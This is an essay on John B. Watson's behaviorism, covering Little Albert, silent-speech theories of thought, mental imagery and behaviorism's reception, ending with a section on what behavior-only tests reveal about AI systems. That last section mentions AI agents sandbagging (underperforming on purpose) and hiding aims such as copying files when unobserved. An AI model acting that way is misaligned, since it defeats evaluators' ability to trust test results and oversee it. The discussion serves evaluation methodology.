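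Later experimenters found that conditioning depends on more than repeated pairing. In 1968 Robert Rescorla published experiments in which rats received shocks during a tone. Rats did not learn to fear the tone if shocks were just as likely when it was off, even though they received as many shocks during the tone as rats that did learn to fear it. Learning depended on whether the tone helped predict shocks. With people, words can replace the pairings. In 1937 Stuart Cook and Richard Harris told people that a shock would follow a green light. The light then produced the skin response that normally accompanies an expected shock, before the experimenters had paired the two. The response fell sharply when they said there would be no more shocks. Experimenters who condition adults therefore have good reason to ask them what they expect, which is a problem for Watson's method because it was meant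 to make such questions unnecessary.

### Albert and the white rat

Watson's most famous experiment applied conditioning to fear. He and Rayner, then a graduate student, published it in 1920. Benjamin, Whitaker and colleagues write in *John B. Watson's Alleged Sex Research* that Watson fully understood its importance to his program.

Watson and Rosalie Rayner tested an infant they called Albert B., who lived in a Baltimore hospital where his mother was a wet nurse. When he was about nine months old, they showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, masks, cotton wool and burning newspapers. None of these frightened him, but he cried when someone struck a steel bar with a hammer behind his head.

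When Albert was eleven months old, Watson and Rayner began striking the bar as he reached for or touched the rat. They did this twice in one session and five times in another a week later. When they then showed him the rat without the noise, he cried and crawled away so quickly that they barely caught him at the edge of the table. Five days later he also reacted badly to a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat, but he played happily with his wooden blocks. About a month after further sessions, he still showed some fear, though less. Watson and Rayner concluded that people can acquire fears by conditioning, that such fears last and spread to similar objects, and that many adult phobias probably begin this way.

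Albert was the only subject, and Watson and Rayner had no comparison infant who heard the noise without the rat. The blocks helped, because Albert's reaction to them showed that he had not become afraid of everything. The later tests are harder to interpret. To strengthen the fear, Watson and Rayner struck the bar when they presented the rabbit and the dog as well as the rat. After that, his fear of those two animals was no longer evidence that fear spreads by itself. The fear was also rather fragile. Albert often calmed down when he sucked his thumb, and they had to pull it out of his mouth to get a reaction. The people who described his reactions also knew what they hoped to see, as the physicists at Nancy did.

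Watson could not easily follow up the Little Albert experiment. Benjamin and colleagues report that Johns Hopkins forced him to resign later in 1920 over his affair with Rayner. No university would hire him after that, and he went into advertising. Albert had already left the hospital, and nobody had tried to remove his fears.

Other psychologists had trouble getting the same result. In 1929 Horace English reported that he had tried and failed to make a fourteen-month-old girl afraid of a wooden toy duck by striking a metal bar. By his account, the noise itself did not frighten her, so there was no fear to transfer to the duck. In 1934 Elsie Bregman published a larger study of fifteen infants. She paired wooden shapes and pieces of colored cloth with a loud, startling bell or with something pleasant, and found no lasting change in how the infants felt about the objects.

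Bregman's failure is more serious, but she did not use animals. The English psychologist C. W. Valentine reported in 1930 that blowing a loud whistle made his small daughter afraid of a caterpillar but not of opera glasses. Martin Seligman later proposed that people learn to fear some things, such as animals, much more easily than others. This would explain why Watson succeeded with a rat and Bregman failed with blocks, though the explanation relies on very few children. If Seligman was right, Watson was also wrong to treat one object as nearly as good as another.

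People can learn fears by conditioning, but Albert's case adds very little to the evidence. Researchers have since conditioned fear in many animals and in adult volunteers, with proper controls. Mary Cover Jones, who consulted Watson, reported in 1924 that she had reduced a small boy's fear of a rabbit by bringing the animal gradually closer while he ate, and therapists still treat phobias by gradual exposure.

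### Is thinking silent speech?

Watson's theory of thought was more important to his program, because he needed to explain what a person is doing while he sits still and works out a problem. His 1913 version placed thought in the larynx, but people who have lost the larynx can still think, as can deaf people who have never spoken. By 1920, Watson was saying that "a whole man thinks with his whole body" and that he had overemphasized language for the sake of elementary students. In the 1930 edition of *Behaviorism*, he said he had never believed that movements of the larynx played the main part.

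Titchener had asked how a behaviorist could know that thinking exists. Watson answered that he inferred it, as in his example of the cigarette case. A man asked how losing both arms would affect his life cannot say much at first, but after sitting quietly for an hour he can give a full answer. Watson reasoned that the man must have been doing something in that hour, and argued that silent language was the only process one had "any objective right to assume."

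The first half of this answer is good, but the second half assumes what Watson needed to prove, because the man might have been doing something in his brain that never reached his muscles. In support, Watson pointed out that children think aloud and that many people then go through a stage of moving only their lips, before an onlooker finally sees nothing. He saw no reason why the process should change its nature as the movements got smaller. His argument makes it plausible that small movements remain, but it does not show that thinking would stop without them.

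In 1920 the best direct evidence for Watson's theory of thought was unpublished work by Lashley, who recorded tongue movements in two dimensions as a line on a smoked drum. When a person whispered a sentence and then thought it, Lashley repeatedly found that the two lines looked the same except for their size. But if the person did something else in between, the lines showed no obvious resemblance. Watson said this didn't count against his theory, because people can say the same word with many different combinations of muscles. That may be true, but it means he would have kept his theory whatever the result, so the matching lines are weak evidence for it.

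In 1925 Agnes Thorson tested the idea more thoroughly, using a device that Lashley had modified. Humphrey reports that her ten subjects' tongues did not always move when they thought in words. When they did, the movement matched that of saying the same words aloud in only 4.4 percent of cases. Two records of a subject whispering the same thing were similar 89 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the subject only thought it. Another researcher, Louis Max, objected that her device was too crude for such small, fast movements. Humphrey replied that a crude instrument should distort the same movement in the same way each time, so it could not easily turn similar movements into different records.

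Edmund Jacobson, who had worked with Titchener's group at Cornell, used a far more sensitive method. He taught people to relax almost completely and then measured electrical activity in their muscles. In sample records from one person, the average voltage from the right arm was 3.6 microvolts at rest and 18.6 when she imagined bending that arm. The arm's voltage usually didn't change when she imagined bending her left foot. The tongue and lips also became active soon after Jacobson asked people to imagine counting or to think about infinity, and went quiet again when he told them to relax.

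These results support Watson more than Thorson's do, because they show that some muscular activity usually accompanies thought. But that activity might just be a side effect of what the brain is doing, or might help it. Humphrey also noticed a problem in Jacobson's control trials, in which Jacobson told people that the next signal would mean "do not bother to think". They must have understood the signal when it came, yet their tongues showed no activity.

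Another approach is to keep the speech muscles busy and see what happens to thought. Rudolf Pintner found that, with practice, people could read silently while saying "la, la, la", and another experimenter solved problems while droning a single vowel. But when M. C. Barlow had 278 schoolchildren memorize lists of twenty nonsense syllables in 1928, those who held a pencil between their teeth remembered fewer at every age. The pencil may simply have distracted them, but psychologists have since found many times that repeating an irrelevant word aloud makes it harder to remember a list. Silent speech therefore seems to help people hold words in memory, but not all thinking seems to consist of it.

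The most direct test was a medical experiment unrelated to behaviorism. Anesthesiologists had begun to use curare, a drug that paralyzes the muscles, and some believed it also made patients unconscious. Patients sometimes had surgery without a general anesthetic. Scott Smith, who doubted that curare sedated anyone, had colleagues paralyze him while he was fully awake.

Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timeline. The infusion began at 2:11 p.m. on January 10, 1946. Nine minutes later Smith could no longer speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was still answering questions correctly with small movements, although he could not breathe unaided or open his eyes. Over the next twenty minutes he lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues put in a breathing tube at 2:45 and gave him the first dose of an antidote at 2:51. When he could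 talk again, he said he had been awake and thinking clearly the whole time. The group published the result in 1947. Thirty years later Smith still remembered feeling as if he were drowning.

If thinking were movement of the tongue and larynx, Smith should have stopped thinking when they stopped moving. He kept thinking, which is very strong evidence against the 1913 version of the theory. The version in which people think with the whole body is harder to refute, because curare does not paralyze the heart or the gut. But few people would attribute Smith's ability to follow the conversation to his gut. Titchener had predicted in 1914 that behaviorists would respond to failures by locating thought in another part of the body.

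The result also rests on a verbal report. Smith's colleagues could see him answering questions only while some of his muscles still worked. Once he was completely paralyzed, he could not show that he was thinking, so they had to rely on what he told them afterwards. Watson considered such reports untrustworthy for scientific purposes.

Smith probably did think while he was paralyzed, although a strict behaviorist could say that he thought nothing and made up the memory later. He remembered what people had said and done around him, which his colleagues could check, and his brain's electrical activity looked like that of someone awake. This evidence shows that he was taking things in, but not quite that he was thinking about them. Still, it would be strange to accept his memory of what he heard and reject his memory of what he thought about it. Anesthesiologists believed him and stopped regarding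 curare as a sedative. His report gave them good reason to do so, and it is hard to see what purely behavioral evidence could have replaced it.

### Are there mental images?

Some of Watson's critics thought he had overlooked mental images. Otis (1920), in *Do We Think in Words?*, described folding an unfamiliar map. He noticed that it bulged where it should be flat, remembered that the first fold usually goes all the way across, and looked for such a crease. He was sure he had done this with images of creases and folding movements, and that no words were necessary. He also pointed out that chess is harder blindfolded, and argued that seeing the board should make no difference if players thought by talking silently to themselves. But a player who thinks that way could still use the board as a reminder of what to say to himself. Otis's account of the map is introspective, so Watson would not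 have accepted it.

Watson's denial of imagery was partly introspective too, because it came from examining his own case. He also cited two psychologists, Angell and Mabel Fernald, who had concluded that nobody could determine objectively what type of imagery a person has. Watson suggested it would be "an interesting confirmation" of their work if the whole doctrine of images turned out to be a mistake, but the lack of a test for images is not evidence that there are none.

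Psychologists now have such a test, which uses binocular rivalry. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer usually sees only one of them at a time. In 2008 Joel Pearson, Colin Clifford and Frank Tong reported an experiment in which participants imagined either green vertical stripes or red horizontal stripes for several seconds. The experimenters then briefly showed them both patterns, one to each eye. Participants tended to see the one they had imagined. The effect was weaker if the screen was bright while they were imagining, as one would expect if imagining uses some of the same visual processes as seeing.

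In a 2018 study, Rebecca Keogh and Pearson compared fifteen people who said they could not form visual images, a condition called aphantasia, with about two hundred other people. Imagining a pattern made the comparison group more likely to see it but had no reliable effect on people with aphantasia. They also included trials with a fake stimulus that was half one pattern and half the other, to catch anyone who just named the pattern they had tried to imagine.

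These experiments answer Watson's doubt about testing. Participants still have to say which pattern they see, but Watson allowed reports of that kind. The researchers identified the people with aphantasia by asking them about their own minds, and the answers predicted how they would do on a task whose result is hard to guess. Nobody in the dispute over imageless thought had a check like this. A later study by Pearson's group, which did not need people to say what they saw, found that most people's pupils are smaller when they imagine something bright than when they imagine something dark, and that people with aphantasia do not show this difference.

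Watson may have had little or no imagery himself. His earlier belief that he had clear images does not rule this out, since people with aphantasia often take phrases like "the mind's eye" for metaphors until they learn that others mean them literally. If so, his introspection may have been accurate, and his mistake was to generalize from it. He seems to have known that his position was weak, though he was still calling images ghosts in 1930. Marr recounts that in 1922 Watson told Russell he had known for some time that he would have to make an admission about images, but had wanted to avoid the problem until he "had forced psychologists away from their old point of view."

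Watson's other claim, that images are a luxury without any function, has held up better. People with aphantasia hold ordinary jobs, and on many tests of visual memory they do about as well as anyone else, apparently by other means. This counts against Otis's confident claim that nobody could grasp a statement about acceleration without picturing a moving body or its path. It does not show that images are useless to the people who have them.

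### Theories and methods

Watson's rule against introspective evidence can be sound even though his theory of the larynx was wrong. Most of the experiments that defeated his theories followed that rule. Macfarlane observed how his rats swam, and Thorson measured tongue movements. Audiologists now use a close relative of Watson's method to test infants' hearing, and they have no better test for a seven-month-old. They teach the baby to turn its head at a sound by lighting up a toy whenever it does so, then make the sound fainter until the baby stops turning.

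Watson's claim that behavior methods have no theoretical limit did depend on his theory that thought consists of small muscle movements. Thinking can continue without those movements, so he had no basis for the claim. Psychologists have to infer much of what goes on in thought from people's performance, their reports and measurements of the brain.

In 1920, Watson came close to taking a more modest position. He wrote that physiologists count the drops of saliva a gland secretes and analyze their chemistry without being able to say what happens inside the gland. They may speculate about the inside as long as the speculation leads to experiments. By that standard, a psychologist may also speculate about mental images if he can say how they would affect a person's choice between red and green stripes.

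## Objectivity and usefulness as reasons to change method

Two of Watson's 1913 arguments did not depend on experimental results. He argued that psychologists should be as objective as physicists and chemists, who do without introspection, and that a science of behavior would be useful outside the laboratory. Either argument might be a good reason to change method, even though neither shows that introspective reports are false.

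### The example of physics and chemistry

Watson complained that after fifty-odd years of experiments, psychology had not become "an undisputed natural science." He expected that if psychologists stopped studying states of consciousness, the barrier between psychology and the other sciences would disappear, and psychology's findings could then be explained in physical and chemical terms.

Physicists do not use introspection because they do not study experience. Similarly, astronomers do not use dissection, but that is no reason for anatomists to give it up. The comparison with physics therefore helps Watson only if one already agrees that psychology is not about experience, and he and Titchener disagreed about that.

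Titchener held that all sciences start from human experience but differ in their point of view. Physicists describe experience without regard to the person who has it, while psychologists describe it as dependent on that person. By this definition, Watson was asking psychologists to stop doing psychology. But this argument is no stronger against Watson than the comparison with physics is against Titchener, because each man had chosen his standard beforehand and no experiment could have shown either man's definition of psychology to be wrong.

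"Objective" can also mean that a procedure's results do not depend on who carries it out or what they hope to find. Researchers can test whether a procedure meets this standard, even in physics, rather than settle the question by definition. Thorndike's timing of animals does well, because anyone with a clock will get about the same figures. Titchener's color matches also do fairly well, while the N-ray experiments did badly even though physicists ran them. If psychologists had applied this standard to each procedure separately, they would have kept some uses of introspection and dropped others.

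Titchener also had some evidence that physics alone was not enough. He quoted the German physiologist Ewald Hering, who wrote in the 1870s that researchers who started from light waves had so far explained only how light passes through the eye. Hering compared research on the nervous system to boring a tunnel, which goes best when people dig from both ends, here the physical and the mental. His own theory of color began at the mental end. Nobody sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue, so he proposed that the visual system treats these pairs as opposites. In the 1950s physiologists found nerve cells that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit, which is roughly the arrangement Hering had proposed, although the cells do not correspond exactly to the colors people see as pure. Hering reached his theory by considering how colors look, although a behaviorist might have reached it by recording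 which color names people combine.

Dewsbury (2013), in *John B. Watson's Early Work and Comparative Psychology*, notes that the call to be scientific came when psychology was striving for a place among the sciences. The comparison with physics may have persuaded psychologists because they wanted that status, but this gives no reason to think they would learn more by working like physicists.

### Whether applied psychologists did without introspection

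Watson wrote that he first became dissatisfied with psychology partly because nobody could apply principles stated in terms of mental contents. He said that any physician or jurist would deny using laboratory psychology in his daily work. By contrast, several branches that had partly separated from experimental psychology were flourishing, and he thought it significant that they depended less on introspection. He listed experimental pedagogy, psychopathology, and the psychology of drugs, advertising, law and mental tests.

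Watson gives sensible examples of experiments that don't require people to describe their experience. Experimenters can find out whether people learn a poem faster by studying it whole or one stanza at a time. They can measure how a dose of caffeine affects the speed and accuracy of someone's work, or how far to trust a witness about colors or moving objects. At Johns Hopkins, a Mr. Ulrich was testing different ways of spacing out practice in rats, and Watson wanted similar experiments on people so that he could compare the results.

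Titchener replied that introspective psychologists had built these fields. Ernst Meumann, to whom experimental pedagogy largely owed its success, presented it as mostly "the psychological experiment applied to the developing and working school-child." William Stern, who held a similar position in the psychology of testimony, was also thoroughly introspective. Titchener considered Alfred Binet, the pioneer of mental tests, almost an extremist in his devotion to introspection. All three saw their practical work as an extension of their training. Titchener also cited the neurologist Arnold Pick, who studied the loss of language after brain damage and blamed the slow progress of psychopathology largely on ignorance of introspective psychology. Pick also used the Würzburg school's idea of imageless thoughts, which Watson had cited as an example of pointless speculation.

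Titchener was right about who these people were, but he did not show that their practical results depended on introspection. In the scale that Binet published with Théodore Simon in 1905, for example, a child repeats a string of digits or says which of two lines is longer, and the examiner records whether the answer is right. Binet's interest in introspection may have helped him think of good questions, but the score does not depend on it. Pick's work supports Titchener better, because Pick used ideas from introspective research to understand what his patients had lost.

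Watson weakened his case by conceding that applied psychologists stated much of their material in introspective terms, which he considered their only fault. If they did, their success hardly proves that psychologists do better without introspection. A simpler explanation for their success is that schools, courts and businesses wanted answers and were willing to pay for them, while nobody outside the laboratories needed to know how many attributes a sensation has. Marr goes further than Watson and claims that introspection could have had no role in the applied psychology of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Pick's work.

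### Titchener's charge that behaviorism was a technology

Titchener's other objection was that Watson was asking psychologists "to exchange a science for a technology." In his view, scientists describe the world from a chosen standpoint without aiming at any practical goal. Watson had a practical goal, the control of behavior, so Titchener classed his program as technology. He thought the exchange was impossible as well as undesirable, because a technology draws on many sciences and on much besides science. Bridge building, for example, could not replace mechanics, because it requires mechanics, along with chemistry and knowledge of what steel costs.

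Watson had partly answered this in advance. He thought people were wrong to call the branches he saw flourishing "applied" psychology, because their researchers were looking for general principles. For example, they found out what caffeine does and left others to decide whether to drink coffee. This is a good answer for experiments on caffeine or memory, which are ordinary science whether or not anyone later uses the results.

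Titchener was still partly right about Watson's priorities. Mills (1998), in *Control*, reports that Samelson was puzzled that Watson called prediction and control the *theoretical* goal of psychology, since people usually regard these as practical matters that follow from a theory. Samelson supposed that practical needs guided Watson's search for theory. Another historian, John Burnham, told Mills that behaviorists wanted a theoretical basis for their practical work but did not much mind which theory it was. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a similar tendency in American psychology generally to value a theory for what it contributes to solving social problems.

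Titchener's definition of science is too narrow. Louis Pasteur studied fermentation partly to help people whose beer and wine had spoiled, but his discoveries about microbes were still scientific. Titchener himself admitted that the practical aim was not essential to behaviorism, and that its position could be set out "in the plain black and white of science." So his objection is to Watson's motives more than to his method.

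### When practical success supports a method

In a footnote, Titchener granted that good results can help to justify a theoretical attitude "for its special day and generation." But he added that people have often worked successfully for a time on insecure foundations. Sailors navigated well by the stars while believing that the heavens turned around the earth. Their success was good evidence that their tables were accurate, but not that their astronomy was correct.

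Practical success supports a method when the method produced the success and a rival method would probably have done worse. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether pupils should learn a poem whole or by stanzas. She could ask them which way felt easier, or count how many readings they need each way. If choosing by the counts regularly leads to quicker learning than choosing by the pupils' impressions, she has good reason to prefer counting for questions of this kind. This result doesn't show whether the pupils had mental images of the poem, and it gives her no reason to think the question foolish. The hearing test for infants supports training by reward in the same limited way.

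Watson had no such comparison in 1913. He predicted that the data would be useful once behaviorists had collected them.

Watson's later success in advertising, a business that depends on influencing behavior, does not necessarily show that his behaviorism was useful. Malone (2014), in *Did John B. Watson Really "Found" Behaviorism?*, notes that Watson seems to have contributed more to management and training than to advertising, and cites the historian Deborah Coon, who questioned the supposed effect of his behaviorism on the advertising of the 1920s. Even if Watson's campaigns had sold a great deal, showing that his theory helped would require knowing whether someone without it could have sold as much.

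### The reception from 1913 to 1920

Samelson searched published and unpublished sources from 1913 to 1920 for reactions to Watson's paper and, as Marr recounts, found "only limited support and a good deal of resistance." He found no contemporary evidence that the paper converted any psychologist. Some leading figures commented on it, but nobody later recalled a dramatic encounter with it. Later textbooks still often described it as the start of a revolution.

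Dewsbury lists Samelson's reasons for the weak response. The First World War disrupted academic life, and mental testing was attracting more interest. Watson had few graduate students to carry on his work, and the paper contained little data and no detailed research plan. Dewsbury adds that citations to the paper may understate its influence, because Watson included it in his 1914 textbook, *Behavior*, and later writers seem to have cited the book more often.

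The demand for useful psychology also hindered Watson at first. He had used that demand to argue for a science based largely on animals, but the jobs were in general and applied psychology. Melvin Haggerty, who had studied animals, wrote to Yerkes in 1912 that he had to turn to other work, partly because of "a demand for general and applied psychology courses." Harvey Carr remembered that students at Chicago avoided animal topics because they feared that being labeled comparative psychologists would hurt their careers. Hugo Münsterberg supported animal research at Harvard but told the university's president that anyone interested only in such research was not a real psychologist. Thorndike moved on to other subjects, and by about 1915 Watson had largely done so too. Dewsbury remarks that less comparative psychology was left for behaviorism to spread into.

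The historian John O'Donnell thinks that Watson wrote the paper mainly to make his own field of animal research more secure within academic psychology. This fits the paper well, since most of its examples are about animals. It also makes the quiet reception less surprising, because psychologists who did not work with animals had little reason to see a defense of animal research as a crisis in their own work.

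### Tests, textbooks and operational definitions

While few psychologists were adopting Watson's theory, many were already collecting the kind of data he wanted. In 1917 and 1918 Yerkes directed a program that gave intelligence tests to about 1.7 million American soldiers. The examiners wanted to know how many questions each man answered correctly and did not need his account of how he reached the answers.

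Mills connects this work with the Progressive movement, whose supporters expected experts to solve social problems scientifically. Universities and psychologists both wanted to show that the new psychology departments were useful. James McKeen Cattell, who later invited Watson to lecture at Columbia, had said in 1904 that if psychology had no useful applications, he would regard his occupation as closer to professional chess playing or sword swallowing than to engineering. The testers had a problem because nobody knew what intelligence was. According to Mills, they got around this by defining it crudely in terms of the test and by comparing groups of people, since studying individuals closely would have been too slow for the industries and institutions that wanted results.

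Behaviorism began to gain ground in the 1920s. Wozniak says it spread by attracting young psychologists, since most older ones did not convert. Several introductory textbooks presented psychology from a behaviorist point of view, including those by Watson (1919), Stevenson Smith and Edwin Guthrie (1921), and John Dashiell (1928). By then many behaviorists disagreed with Watson. Some described behavior as purposive, and others hoped to explain consciousness physiologically. O'Donnell thinks Watson himself had only a handful of followers in the 1920s, because psychologists distinguished his views from behaviorism.

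In the 1930s operationism gave behaviorists a new way to imitate physics. The physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed in 1927 that scientists define a concept by the operations they use to measure it. Skinner defined a psychological concept this way in his 1931 doctoral thesis, and two articles by Stevens helped popularize the practice. For example, a rat counted as hungry if the researcher had reduced its weight to 80 percent of its weight when fed freely, and anyone with a scale could repeat the procedure.

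Such definitions make experiments easier to repeat, but they do not guarantee that different procedures produce the same thing. An experimenter can make an animal thirsty by withholding water, giving it salt solution or feeding it dry food. Mills points out that these methods affect behavior differently, so a researcher who calls all the results "thirst" is assuming they are the same and needs to test that. Physicists who defined the electron by their measurements still had to find out how electrons behave outside the laboratory. Mills thinks psychologists borrowed this way of defining terms but often forgot to do the further work.

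After the Second World War, the American government paid for a large mental health profession, and its managers wanted treatments that were short, cheap and effective. Practitioners of behavior modification, who tried to change patients' behavior directly, offered to provide them. Civil rights lawyers later challenged these practitioners in court to show that their programs in mental hospitals worked, and Mills reports that the lawyers often won. This was a stricter test of usefulness than any Watson had faced, because the lawyers had an interest in finding failures.

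### What the citation counts show

Braat and colleagues tested the common claim that behaviorism dominated American psychology between about 1920 and 1960. They used data on 119,278 English-language articles published in 246 journals between 1920 and 1970, and they wanted to avoid deciding in advance who was a behaviorist. An earlier study had searched for words such as "conditioning", but most articles from this period have no abstract, and many behaviorists did not use such words in their titles.

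Braat and colleagues took the 200 or so most-cited authors in each decade and counted how often articles cited each pair of them together. A computer program compared each count with the number expected by chance, given how often articles cited each author. It then grouped authors who tended to be cited together into clusters. Only then did the researchers look for the clusters that contained most of the people historians call behaviorists.

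The table gives each cluster's share of the most-cited authors and of their citations, in percent. In every period the largest cluster consisted mainly of people who measured mental abilities or personality.

| Period | Behaviorist share of authors | Behaviorist share of citations | Largest cluster's share of authors | Largest cluster's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1930 | 19 | 19 | 32 | 33 |
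| 1931–1940 | 25 | 30 | 38 | 37 |
| 1941–1950 | 28 | 28 | 33 | 31 |
| 1951–1960 | 27 | 27 | 43 | 41 |
| 1961–1970 | 28 | 27 | 35 | 34 |

Behaviorists never made up more than 28 percent of the most-cited authors, and the figures are probably too high, because the program grouped people whom psychologists discussed together, whether or not they agreed. In the 1940s the behaviorist cluster included the Gestalt psychologists Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, who studied perception as organized wholes, and even William James, who had died in 1910. The figure for the 1930s combines two clusters.

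Some individual citation counts are surprising. Articles in the 1920s cited Titchener 372 times and Watson 234 times. Articles in the 1950s cited Clark Hull, who tried to derive the laws of learning from formal postulates, 1,538 times and Skinner only 600 times, although historians usually call Skinner the leading postwar behaviorist. Freud was the most-cited author from the 1930s on.

Wozniak describes behaviorism as moving steadily into the mainstream between 1913 and the early 1930s, whereas Mills says it was in retreat across the social sciences in the 1930s and recovered in the late 1940s. The counts show no sign of a retreat in the psychology journals, where the behaviorist share was higher in the 1930s than in the 1920s. That share hardly changed between 1940 and 1970, so behaviorism did not collapse after the war either. Citations to the leading authors in the cluster roughly quadrupled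 over the same period as the whole field grew.

Braat and colleagues also examined the 100 most frequent terms in article titles. In the 1920s a cluster of nine terms, among them "behavior", "maze" and "white rat", looked behaviorist. There were 15 such terms in the 1940s, 23 in the 1950s and 21 in the 1960s. The later clusters include general words such as "effect" and "function", so the growth is partly in the language of experiments. Still, behaviorist vocabulary became more common while the behaviorists' share of citations stayed about the same. Perhaps psychologists published a lot of behaviorist work that few people cited, or perhaps non-behaviorists adopted behaviorist topics and methods.

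The study has several limits, most of which Braat and colleagues acknowledge. It covers citations in journal articles but not in books, counts only the first author of each cited work, and includes some British journals. It does not measure what professors taught, what students wrote in their dissertations or what the public read. A school of thought could control much of the teaching in a field without receiving most of its citations. Kenneth Spence, Hull's leading follower, supervised 72 doctoral students at Iowa, and Mills says nearly all remained faithful to his approach.

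The clusters reflect what people worked on, which is a more serious limit for the question of method. A mental tester who counted correct answers was following Watson's rule about data even if he never cited him. The figures therefore count strongly against the idea that most psychologists belonged to the behaviorist school, but they don't show how many had stopped using introspection as evidence.

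### Explanations for behaviorism's rise

Malone thinks that the collapse of introspective psychology was predictable and the rise of a behavioral psychology inevitable. He regards Watson as an effective promoter of a movement already under way. The long quarrels over imageless thought and the meaning of "consciousness" support him to some extent. But introspective psychology had not collapsed in 1913, and Titchener was still the most-cited psychologist of the 1920s, even if some of those citations came from his critics. He died in 1927, and by the 1930s he was no longer among the three most-cited authors in his cluster, which Gestalt psychologists now led. Titchener's kind of introspective psychology therefore declined later than a story about Watson's paper would suggest, and behaviorists were not the only ones to replace it.

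Costall (2006), in *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that introspection had never been psychologists' dominant method and that they never gave it up. He quotes Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1931 that the revolution in research had been slight: "Objective work continued; introspective work continued." Woodworth lived through the period, and his account fits the forty years of objective experiments before 1913. But he may have underestimated how far psychologists changed their view of what their science was for. Samelson, who was skeptical about Watson's early influence, still thought that Watson was the first to make control a fundamental aim of psychology.

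The demand for useful results explains the spread of behavioral data better than the spread of behaviorism. Psychologists who wanted to be useful could give tests, and the citation counts suggest that more leading psychologists worked on tests than on conditioning. Mills thinks some early behaviorists, such as Albert Weiss and J. R. Kantor, had little influence because they offered theory without practical uses.

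Evidence also played a part. Thorndike's methods gave results that other people could check, and young psychologists had good reason to prefer them to disputes that nobody knew how to settle. This supported behavioral experiments, but not Watson's particular theories. His accounts of mazes and thought fared badly, but his general program still gained ground. It succeeded much more because its methods were workable and there was a demand for results than because anyone had shown that introspective reports are worthless.

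### The cognitive turn

From the late 1950s more and more psychologists went back to explaining behavior by mental processes. Computers made this respectable, because a programmer can describe how a machine stores and compares information without supposing that it is conscious. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account of language. Practical work with animals also supplied evidence against a behaviorist theory. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertising displays. In 1961 they reported that a raccoon they had trained to put coins in a container began to rub the coins together and would not let go of them, although it lost food by doing so. Under that theory, the food should have strengthened the trained action, but the raccoon drifted toward what raccoons naturally do with food.

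The cognitive psychologists changed what psychology tried to explain more than they changed the data it used. In an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorized up to six digits and then pressed a lever to show whether a new digit was one of them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg inferred that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones, one at a time. Watson would have objected to this inference, but he could not have objected to recording lever presses and response times.

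Some of the founders of cognitive psychology recognized that they still had much in common with behaviorists. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram joked in 1960 that they must be "subjective behaviorists." Stevan Harnad later called cognitive psychologists "really just a species of behaviourist", because their data can only be what an organism or a machine does. Watson liked to compare psychology to physics, and John Anderson's textbook used the same comparison against him, likening mental structures to atoms, which physicists inferred before anyone could observe them.

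The psychologist Donald Hebb gave Watson some credit because denying mental processes had forced psychologists to find better evidence for them. Hebb argued that in 1913 the whole case for these processes seemed to rest on introspection, which was too weak to support it. His argument has some merit, although researchers had been timing mental processes since the 1860s, well before anyone proposed to deny them.

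Costall objects that cognitive psychologists kept Watson's picture of behavior as mere movement, separate from anything mental, and so made it mysterious how behavior could be evidence about a mind. Psychologists also returned to consciousness more slowly than to memory or attention. Ulric Neisser left it out of his influential 1967 textbook, *Cognitive Psychology*, because he did not believe it was just another stage in a mechanical flow of information.

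Cognitive psychologists also kept asking people what they were thinking. Miller, Galanter and Pribram said they were willing to pay attention to what people told them about their ideas and plans. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, based much of their theory of human problem solving on transcripts of people thinking aloud, the method Watson had recommended in 1920.

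## What tests of behavior alone can show about an AI system

Companies and governments judge AI systems mostly by the systems' behavior in tests. The system is usually a large language model or an agent. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write new text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, search the web or send messages. A tester gives the system questions or tasks, records its answers and actions, and scores them. Behavior-only evaluation means judging a system only from these records, without examining its internal workings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, write that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioral.

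This practice is close to methodological behaviorism, the rule that psychology's data and aims concern behavior, and several of Watson's reasons for that rule carry over. The evidence is public, because anyone with access to a model can give it the same tasks and compare the results. Testers can find out whether an agent deletes files its user wanted to keep, just as Watson could find out which wavelengths an animal responds to, without deciding whether the agent or the animal is conscious. Testers also share the aim Watson set for psychology, to predict and control behavior.

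None of these reasons counts against looking inside the system. Watson excluded introspection but allowed physiology. He removed rats' eyes and olfactory bulbs to learn how the rats found their way through mazes, and he hoped to explain psychology's findings in physical and chemical terms. A language model is a neural network, and its internal activity consists of numbers. Two researchers who give the same network the same input can measure the same numbers. Someone who accepts Watson's rule about evidence can therefore distrust a model's reports about its own states and still use evidence from measuring or altering its internal activity.

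### Ability, tendency and hidden aims

Tests of behavior are good evidence about an AI system's abilities, fairly good evidence about its tendencies, and poor evidence that it has no hidden aim. For a company that wants an agent to manage its files, the ability might be restoring a lost backup, the tendency might be usually checking with someone before deleting anything, and the hidden aim might be copying the files elsewhere once nobody is watching.

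A single success nearly proves that a system has an ability, unless it succeeded by luck or learned the answer in training. A single failure is much weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability, because the tester may have given poor instructions or the system may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) draw a similar lesson in *Position* from research on animals, where failing to detect a capacity does not establish that the animal lacks it.

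To learn about a tendency, the tester has to count how often the behavior occurs. If an agent completes 300 tasks without deleting anything improperly, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it makes improper deletions in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks of that kind. This assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do.

Average scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its success rate on a single try is 83 percent. Any four of its six answers will include at least one correct answer, but all four will be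 correct in only 5 of the 15 possible selections, or 33 percent. The paper's strictest measure is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all correct.

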